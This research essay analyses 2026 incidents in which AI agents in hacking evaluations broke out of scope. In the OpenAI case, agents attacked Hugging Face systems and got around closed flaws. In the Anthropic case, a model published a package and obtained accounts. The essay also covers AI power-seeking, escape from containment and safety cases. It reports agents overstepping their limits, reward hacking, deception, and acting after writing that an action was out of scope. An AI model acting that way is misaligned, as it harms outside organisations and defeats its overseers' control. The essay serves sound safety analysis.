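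| Judgement of goals | Misaligned: cheating to get a high score | Misaligned: biased reasoning and recklessness | Persistent pursuit of the task, with deception as a by-product | Unintended actions with minimal impact |
| What ended it | Many agents stopping, Hugging Face cutting access, OpenAI blocking the test | A time limit for Mythos 5, the research model's own decision to stop | A security alert and a shutdown | Anthropic suspending live internet access in internal evaluations |

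Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) makes the same distinction between its own tests, which were open by mistake, and AISI's, which were open by choice. Neither set of tests shows that a network barrier fails against a competent model, because there was no barrier. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against bounded interfaces, as are the October cases in which a technical restriction was in place. If a restriction was only a written instruction, the case shows how the model treats instructions rather than whether bounded interfaces work.

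The attack is strong evidence against boundaries that let highly competent agents send complex requests to a powerful program. OpenAI's agents could run any code and send many kinds of requests to a large, complicated server that had its own route to the internet. Closing the known flaws stopped them for less than two days. Babcock and colleagues had warned that a player could take over a console using only a game controller, and the agents had far more to work with. An operator who relies on such a boundary should expect the agents to find flaws in the program.

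The attack provides much less evidence about narrow interfaces, because nobody tested one as simple as the furniture maker's payment program, which accepts a supplier and an amount. Some narrower limits did hold during the attack. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent obtained a temporary credential that let it read information about a single Hugging Face machine and its workload. The system denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Other agents got much further with broader credentials, so the narrow one limited that agent but did not stop the overall attack.

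The misconfigurations still matter when choosing a safeguard, because they show that a company can believe it has isolated a model when it hasn't. The fourth Anthropic incident happened in January, and the company found it in August. These cases don't show that isolation fails when it is in place.

### Whether one change would have prevented the breaches

Nobody has repeated any of these events in full with one factor changed. But some of the developers ran experiments on parts of them, and differences between the models give further clues.

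Much less competent agents probably could not have carried out the Hugging Face attack, because it depended on finding unknown flaws in the software of more than one organisation. This is an inference, and the only direct evidence is on a related point. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the exchange of messages. METR adds that the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time.

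A modest cut in competence would not have prevented the other events. An early version of Opus 4.6, an older model than Mythos 5, broke into outside systems, and Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent the false tip. ThreatCluster's *Claude Models Breach Security During Cyber Evaluations*, a digest of news reports, mentions weak passwords and services that required no login, which would explain why the break-ins did not need exceptional skill. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs, and the five models other than GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mythos 5's higher rate might be due to its competence, its tendencies or both, so it is an inference that a weaker model would have behaved better there. METR's October review attributed the low catastrophic risk to limited ability, but that limit did not prevent these smaller harms.

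The evidence on goals is better. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model read, it stopped immediately in 90% of the reruns. When three of the model's own steps followed the reminder, it stopped in only 40%, and without a reminder it never stopped. The model's competence and access were the same in every rerun. A stronger and more lasting tendency to stay within the task would therefore probably have prevented much of the harm, although the reruns used edited transcripts and simulated results.

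Other evidence that the environment was real had much less effect. Signs such as genuine security certificates made Mythos 5 more likely to write that it might be on the real internet, but it still acted outside its sandbox about as often. A plain statement that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most of its reruns.

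Anthropic also built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident and tested newer models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is evidence that training can make such actions considerably less frequent, but at a rate of 30%, the chance of at least one in three runs is still about 66%.

OpenAI reports a larger difference from the same kind of experiment on the Hugging Face attack. In preliminary tests, the rate at which its agents attacked systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level when they ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its coding product. Many of the agents in the attack had written that it was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." METR found that such reasoning rarely changed what the agents did.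 One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to e-mail a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, but none tried to alert a human.

OpenAI traced part of this tendency to training. Some training tasks were impossible to solve as intended, and training rewarded agents that got around this by exploiting their environment. The rate of such probing rose over one training run. Giving the agents different goals would therefore have required training them differently. OpenAI noticed the pattern only when it reviewed the records after the attack.

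No comparable experiment exists for the other two sets of events, so the answers for both are inferences. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. Such an instruction might have prevented some of the actions, but the effect of Anthropic's reminders faded quickly, which suggests that it would not have prevented them all. In the October cases, a model that stopped when it met a restriction would have avoided most of the unintended actions.

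Without egress, the agents could not have harmed outsiders in any of the four sets of events. This is also an inference, but close to certain, because an agent can't break into a company's systems if none of its requests reach them. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the tests had been isolated as intended. To prevent the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had to remove every service with a route outside, as well as the direct connection. Even then, its own network would have been at risk. Agents had taken administrator control of the package server on 26 June, and on 19 July they took control of a group of machines in OpenAI's research environment.

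Withholding credentials would have helped least in the tests with an open internet connection. Mythos 5 needed an account to publish its package, so it looked for a phone number and tried to find money to pay for it. It failed to get the money, but after many hundreds of actions it found another way to register. AISI's agents also created accounts for themselves. These cases are direct evidence that an agent on the open internet can often obtain a credential that its operator never gave it. In the October cases, some public websites would probably have accepted a submission from anyone, so withholding credentials might have made no difference.

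At Hugging Face, credentials mattered more. Agents tried to create accounts there, but OpenAI saw no sign that they succeeded, so the attack probably depended on user credentials that people had left exposed. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials and closed off access, some of the remaining agents noted that their keys no longer worked. But agents also took over an outside application that required no login, so some harm would have occurred without any credentials.

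### Cutting off the internet

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It could instead have stopped testing its most competent models, relied on the training that had made newer models less reckless, or given its tests better monitors. In its September assessment, Anthropic reported progress on both training and monitoring but said it could not find a single cause of the biased reasoning. Removing the connection worked on every model at once, and Anthropic didn't need to know why any of them had misbehaved.

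The other organisations also cut back access. On 20 July OpenAI at first blocked all outbound network access from the affected workloads, and later removed the package server from that environment. AISI decided to make testers justify internet access each time. This supports Stix and colleagues' claim that operators can limit a system's surroundings before they understand its capabilities or tendencies.

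However, the choice shows which measure was quickest and most dependable for these organisations, not which factor did most to cause the breaches. They also worked on the models. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and began adding more safety training for its most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that both companies were pausing some training and releases.

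Suspending internet access also hinders safety research. AISI had allowed access because a human attacker would have it, and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Developers who rely on a model's limited competence for safety need that measurement to be accurate. A stored copy of selected web pages would preserve some of the realism, and OpenAI plans to provide such a service for its high-risk tests.

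In Babcock and colleagues' terms, blocking internet access is a light or medium burden for an internal test, because no customer is waiting for the result. It would be a heavy burden for a commercial agent that books travel or repairs live websites. The suspension is therefore good evidence that a developer will give up access when the loss is small, but little evidence of whether companies would do the same with their products.

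### Who was counted

Most of these cases became public because the organisations that ran the tests chose to disclose them. According to Anthropic, none of the organisations affected in the incidents disclosed in July had noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them (Fortune, 2026). The Hugging Face attack was an exception, as the company detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. Other companies may have had similar incidents that they haven't found or published.

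Hacking tests are also an unusual setting, because the models were told to attack something, ran without the usual filters and sometimes had no legitimate way to succeed. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and estimates that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. The October cases are a reason for some caution about this view, because they occurred in internal use as well as in tests.

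The most important gap in the evidence is how often limits held. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case of similar severity. This suggests that incidents this severe were rare, but most of those transcripts may never have involved an attempt to cross a limit. AISI's clear rate of 10 runs in 122 measures how often agents misused access they already had.

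METR's figures come closest to showing how well the barrier worked. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents that week, and about 700 joined the attack. If the total was 20,000, 96.5% did not take part, but nobody has reported how many of those tried to get out and failed. An operator needs that number to judge how well a barrier works. The network controls that blocked the agent's direct connection on 9 July could have recorded every other blocked attempt too.

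## How goals, competence and access combine

An operator who knows how often a system tries to cross a limit, and how often it succeeds, can estimate how much harm the successful attempts will do. The operator can also use the estimate to see how goals, competence and access combine, and how much changing one of them would help.

### A model of expected loss

A simple model multiplies four numbers:

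Expected loss = tasks × chance of an attempt × chance of success × loss per success.

An attempt is any action that would cross a limit, whether it comes from a planted instruction, a mistake or recklessness. The chance of an attempt depends mostly on the system's goals, the chance that an attempt succeeds mostly on its competence, and the loss from each successful attempt mostly on what the system can get access to.

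Suppose a large company's invoice assistant handles 1,000,000 tasks a year (all figures here are invented). It attempts a forbidden payment in 1 task in 10,000, or 100 times a year. Half of these attempts succeed, and each success costs the company $20,000, so the expected loss is $1,000,000 a year.

The company then has its payment program refuse payments above $500. If the cap is firm, the 50 successes cost at most $500 each, and the loss falls to at most $25,000. To get the same reduction without the cap, the company would have to improve the assistant's goals until attempts fell to 1 task in 400,000, or limit its competence until the success rate fell from 50% to 1.25%.

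The company then upgrades to a more competent model, which gets around the cap in 5 of its 50 successes. Those 5 cost $20,000 each and the other 45 cost $500 each, for a total of $122,500. The cap still prevents most of the original loss, but the loss is almost five times what it was when the cap always held.

The best way to reduce the loss further has also changed. Lowering the cap to $100 would save only $18,000, because most of the loss now comes from the five payments that avoid the cap. Repairing the payment program so that half as many payments avoid it would save $48,750, and halving the number of attempts would save $61,250.

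Because the model multiplies its terms, halving any one of them halves the loss. Safety therefore can't be attributed to goals, competence or access alone. A more useful comparison is how far each can be changed, what would be given up by changing it, and whether the change would make another one worse.

With the cap, clerks have to pay the genuine invoices that are for more than $500. If these make up 2% of genuine invoices and each takes $5 of a clerk's time, handling them costs the company $100,000 a year. The cap is still well worth having, because even the leaky cap saves $877,500.

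However, a cap can increase the number of attempts. An assistant that has to pay a genuine $900 invoice can no longer do so in the approved way, so it may split the payment, as a model did in the bank simulation by Yu and colleagues, or look for another route. If attempts became ten times as common, the company would lose $1,225,000 with the leaky cap, more than it lost with no cap. The company can reduce this danger by giving the assistant an approved way to pass large invoices to the clerk.

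### Where the model breaks down

The model treats its four terms as separate, but competence can affect all of them. A company with a more competent AI system will probably give it more work. The system may also make fewer mistakes, succeed more often when it attempts something forbidden, and find larger sums to move.

Suppose an even better model handles 2,000,000 tasks and attempts a forbidden payment in only 1 task in 20,000. It still makes 100 attempts. If 80 succeed and a fifth of those get round the cap, the loss is $352,000, almost three times as much as before, even though the assistant misbehaves in a smaller share of its tasks.

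A single formula also hides the different ways harm can occur. Sienicki and Sienicki argue against multiplying capability, autonomy and access into one measure of catastrophic risk. Such a formula would give zero risk for a system with no autonomy, even though a person could use that system to do severe harm. They propose examining each pathway to harm separately, along with the barriers that could interrupt it. They add that blocking one pathway may not reduce the overall risk much if others remain open or if several barriers share a weakness.

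Averages are least useful for very rare and very large losses. A one-in-a-million chance each year of losing $100 billion has an expected cost of $100,000 a year. The five large thefts in the earlier example cost the same amount, but a company can budget for them, while the rare loss would bankrupt it. Records of past losses would not help the company estimate the danger either, because 1,000 years without such a loss would be unsurprising even if the chance were ten times higher.

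Some losses are also permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future from disasters that people could recover from. After a theft, a company can repair its payment program and try again. Nobody can learn from a permanent catastrophe in this way, so a low average loss isn't enough, and an operator needs good reason to believe that the system can't cause such a catastrophe at all.

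### Whether most goals favour gaining resources

The model assumes that the chance of an attempt is fixed, but a system's goals might make attempts more likely as its opportunities grow. This worry comes from the *instrumental convergence* thesis, which Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom developed. They argued that intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things, such as staying in operation and having more resources, because these would help them achieve almost any final goal. For example, a robot can't fetch coffee after someone switches it off, and a robot that makes paperclips can make more with more money and machines.

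A common reply, which Drexler made about services that finish in seconds, is that a system with bounded aims need not seek extra resources. Suppose an assistant must pay one invoice by noon and has a 99% chance of succeeding by the approved route. Taking over a spare server would raise this to 99.5%, but there is a 2% chance that someone would notice and shut the assistant down. Its overall chance of success would fall to about 97.5%, so taking the server isn't worth the risk.

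The reply is weaker when the assistant has no chance of paying the invoice in the approved way, because even an unapproved plan with a 10% chance of success is then an improvement. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tasks they could not solve. An agent with a bounded aim may also seek more resources if getting them has no downside, because it could always use more computing power to check its work again.

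As Shah noted about Drexler's services, a deadline doesn't remove every reason to avoid shutdown. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that any goal that takes time to achieve gives an agent a reason to keep running for that long, whether that is ten seconds or five years.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the most detailed reply to the thesis. Thorstad separates three claims that its supporters often run together:

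- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad would find money useful for many purposes but would not rob a bank, even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. An AI system could likewise have several goals that restrain one another. The argument for catastrophe depends on the claim that AI systems would pursue power far enough to cause one, and Thorstad thinks its supporters have mostly defended the claim that power would be useful to them.

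One defence of the last claim is that developers often fail to give systems the goals they intend. Researchers rewarded one simulated agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue but doubts that they will make systems willing to disempower everyone. An agent that valued green tea slightly too much, for example, would be misaligned but not dangerous.

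Thorstad adds that these examples involve very simple systems, while language models understand what people mean. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. The refusal shows that the model could recognise a terrible plan, but is weak evidence about what an agent would do. In the 2026 attack, many agents wrote that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway.

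### What the theorems about power show

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize the thesis in 2021. Their theorem covers agents that move between a finite number of states and receive a reward in each. Very roughly, if one choice leads to more options than another, it is at least as good under most ways of assigning rewards to the states.

Suppose an agent will end up permanently in one of six states, one of which is being switched off. If each state is equally likely to carry the highest reward, the agent has only a one-in-six chance of preferring to be switched off. This simplified case shows why an agent with a randomly assigned goal would usually prefer to avoid shutdown.

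Thorstad objects that developers don't assign goals at random. An agent acts on the goals it has, so counting the goals it might have had is little help in predicting its behaviour unless training was likely to produce those goals. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it.

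Supporters of the theorem could accept this result, but then developers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. Or they could say that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then no one could predict what the agent will do from the number of states. This is a good objection to basing a forecast directly on the theorem, but it doesn't show that real agents will accept shutdown.

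In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines having more power as being able to choose from a larger set of possible results, including results that depend partly on chance. On several versions of this definition, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose the more powerful of two positions. However, many pairs of positions can't be ranked without knowing what the agent wants.

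Tarsney proves this with two kinds of control over a lottery, which are easiest to follow with ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the other nine then has a 1 in 9 chance. In position B, it can give one outcome a 1 in 4 chance, and each of the others has a 1 in 12 chance. The better position depends on the agent's goals:

| Agent | Value of A | Value of B |
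|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is content with almost any result prefers a position that lets it rule out the one bad result, while an agent that cares about a single result prefers a position that makes that result more likely. Ranking the two positions by power would not predict both choices.

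The difficulty largely disappears for an agent with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, because it could then bring about nearly any result it wanted. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most agents of the kind he models, unless their prospects were already very good or they would lose a great deal by seeking it. The thesis would predict much less in a world where many powerful parties hold one another in check. Gallow, another philosopher who tested the thesis with decision theory, is more sceptical. Tarsney reports that Gallow accepts that some means are useful for many ends but does not count power among them.

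Tarsney's argument gives little reason to expect an assistant to seek power if it can move at most $20,000 and can't contact anyone outside the company, because almost absolute power is not among its options. The same goals could lead to very different behaviour if the system had wide access and the competence to use it. Tarsney doesn't claim that future systems will have random goals, or that developers will find it hard to train an aversion to seeking power. But he thinks an even chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

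### Escape and recklessness

An agent may break out of a sandbox because it seeks lasting freedom from human control, or because escaping is the quickest way to finish its task. Suppose the invoice assistant finds a forgotten bank password. A reckless assistant uses it to pay a $900 invoice that the cap blocked, then moves on to the next invoice. An assistant that seeks lasting freedom keeps the password, obeys the cap while people are watching, and waits until it can use the money to rent a server for a copy of itself.

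Both actions break the company's rules, but different measures would prevent them. An approved way to pay large invoices would remove the reckless assistant's reason for using the password. It would not stop the other assistant, whose goal had nothing to do with the invoice.

Past incidents are also more useful for predicting recklessness than escape attempts. A reckless system tends to cross limits whenever they are in its way, so the company can count its attempts and estimate the losses. A system that seeks to escape may not try for years because it expects to fail, then try when its chance of success is high. The company could predict very little about that attempt from the system's record of good behaviour.

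The evidence from 2026 mostly concerns recklessness. Anthropic found no aims beyond the assigned tasks in its four incidents, and most agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to learn how their test was scored. Recklessness can still do serious damage, since a database is stolen whatever the agent's reason for taking it. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a system can cause a catastrophe without being hostile. They also argue that a capable system need not seek resources, and that whether it does depends on its objective and constraints.

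The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes how an AI system might choose between cooperating and going "rogue", by which he means seeking power in ways that people don't want. The system compares its best rogue option with its best alternative. Its choice depends on how much it values the power it might gain, how much it dislikes the methods, how bad failure would be for it, and how satisfied it is with cooperating.

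On this account, a barrier can deter a system from trying to escape even if some attempts would succeed. Suppose a system assigns 100 points to a successful escape, 0 to a failed one and 60 to cooperating. If it has a 70% chance of escaping, an attempt is worth 70 points on average, so the system tries. If a better sandbox cuts the chance to 50%, an attempt is worth only 50 points, so the system cooperates.

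This effect depends on the system judging its chances sensibly. A reckless agent that mistakes a real company for a simulation doesn't consider the harm or the risk of being stopped, so a barrier protects against it only by blocking its actions.

### Carlsmith's case for limiting weaker systems

In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith argues that a system's options depend on its capabilities and its environment. The environment includes the company's computers and security, and conditions in the wider world, such as how well governments could coordinate a response if a system copied itself elsewhere. This is close to the competence-and-resources view, but Carlsmith treats it as both a reason to restrict environments and a warning about how long restrictions will last.

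His argument has four main steps:

1. Advanced systems may find strategies that people can't think of in advance or can't recognise while they are happening.
2. People can't reliably close off strategies of this kind by themselves.
3. Limiting competence can't solve the problem for a superintelligence, because a system that is far better than people at every mental task can't also lack those skills.
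4. Developers will therefore need to know how to give systems safe motivations before they build a superintelligence.

The first step doesn't require the system to be cleverer than everyone guarding it. Carlsmith imagines two equally skilled robbers, one protecting a painting in a museum and the other trying to steal it. The guard might be able to think of any single method the thief could use, but there would still be far too many to block, and most would look innocent until the painting was gone.

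Bostrom was more pessimistic about confining a superintelligence, writing that "sooner or later, it will out". *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* presents his two classes of control methods in a table. *Capability control* includes "boxing" a system by limiting what it can sense and do, "stunting" it with inferior hardware or data, creating incentives, and setting triggers that shut it down. *Motivation selection* includes giving the system ethical rules and teaching it to stay within certain limits. Capability control therefore covers limits on both actions and competence, and Bostrom's doubts apply to both.

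According to a summary published by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom thought developers would have to put either kind of control in place before a system became superintelligent. Afterwards, the system might have too great an advantage for people to restrain it. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's book, suggests that boxing, stunting and shutdown triggers would only delay a superintelligence.

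A delay can still be valuable if people use it. A barrier that holds for five years gives researchers enough time if they need four to learn how to give systems safe goals, but if they need ten, it only postpones the problem. Bostrom's forecast is also more convincing for a system that can send complicated requests to many machines and people than for one as restricted as Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle.

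Carlsmith accepts that outside limits could in principle contain even a superintelligence. But he thinks people would need help from other AI systems with better-than-human skills to find and close its escape routes. Those helpers would have to be trustworthy, or they might leave routes open on purpose. People would then have to establish that the helpers have safe goals, which is the problem outside limits were supposed to avoid.

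Limiting a system's actions is much more promising when the system is weaker, because people have fewer strategies to block and can recognise more of them. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which systems can help greatly with research but can't disempower humanity, given the safeguards around them. People could use these systems to study AI motivation and improve security, then rely less on restrictions for the next generation. He considers this one of humanity's most promising paths.

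*Superintelligence 13* also reports Bostrom's concern that developers would struggle to stunt a system enough to make it safe while keeping it useful. Carlsmith acknowledges that a system no better than people overall could still be far better than them at one dangerous skill. The security breaches in 2026 fit this concern, because agents found previously unknown software flaws but could not finish many of their assigned tasks.

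There is still a strong case for narrow limits on weaker systems. A limit that stops today's invoice assistant from emptying the account is useful even if a superintelligence could defeat it. Carlsmith recommends working on motivation and restrictions as fully as possible at the same time, so that each protects people if the other fails. But he wants reliance on restrictions to be temporary, and is sceptical of any plan that depends on them to contain a superintelligence.

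### Who can change and check each factor

A company that buys access to a model usually can't retrain it, and the company that trained it can't cancel its customers' bank passwords.

| Factor | Developer of the model | Company deploying it | Outside parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Can change them through training | Can write instructions and avoid impossible tasks | Can test how the model behaves |
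| Competence | Can choose the training data and how much to train | Can choose a weaker or narrower model | Can supply missing knowledge or tools |
| Access | Can build limits into its products | Can withhold credentials, network access and money | Can refuse requests, as a bank or website does |

A developer's changes reach every customer at once. If 1,000 companies each expected to lose $122,500, training that halved the chance of an attempt would reduce their total expected loss by about $61 million. Each company would still have to set its own payment cap. But a training mistake would also reach every customer, while a badly set cap would affect only the company that set it.

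A company, regulator or auditor also needs to check that the protection works. They can organise the evidence into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Engineers have long used these for aircraft and nuclear plants. Feakins (2026) notes in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases have become prominent in the safety policies of leading AI developers.

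*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and distinguishes two ways to argue that a system's limits make it safe. An *intrinsic* claim is that something inside the model makes the harmful act infeasible, for example because the model lacks the knowledge. A *control* claim is that something outside the model prevents the act, for example because the model can't connect to the internet or can call only approved tools. The same behaviour can support either claim, depending on its cause. The claim is intrinsic if training makes the model refuse a request, and a control claim if a separate filter blocks the request.

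A developer needs more than a series of failed tests to support an intrinsic claim that a model lacks certain knowledge. Retraining the model gives the best evidence, but an outside tester usually needs the developer's help to do it. To support a control claim, the deploying company has to show that the barrier holds against a competent attacker. The furniture maker's bank, for example, can test whether it refuses a forbidden payment without knowing anything about the model.

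Lee and colleagues include refusals and the absence of lasting goals among intrinsic claims. Keeping these separate from missing competence is safer, because a model that refuses still has the knowledge, and someone who gets past the refusal can use it. Goals are also the hardest factor to check, since a system might behave well in every test but differently when it has a real opportunity.

Intrinsic claims can also go out of date even if the deploying company changes nothing. Lee and colleagues note that many companies build products on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. Suppose the furniture maker relies on its assistant being unable to write a working payment program. An update could give the model that skill. A firm cap in the payment program would still apply, but the company would have to retest whether the updated model could bypass it. Lee and colleagues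 found that no more than about a tenth of the studies linked safety claims to post-deployment monitoring and management, so many safety cases might miss such a change.

Control claims can make up for weak intrinsic claims. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) presents a safety case for a company it calls RobotCorp. It builds on an earlier case from Google DeepMind, which relied on arguments that the system lacked certain abilities. One objection was that an AI system might use strategies unlike any human's, so comparing it with skilled people could understate the danger. The paper proposes no better threshold.

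Many such objections would defeat a case that rested only on inability. They mattered less for RobotCorp because its case relied heavily on outside controls, and according to the paper, there is a strong argument for removing the inability branch altogether. But the controls faced their own serious, unresolved objection that the system might act faster than people could respond. A company that drops the argument from inability has to show that its controls work against a system with the abilities the company can no longer rule out.
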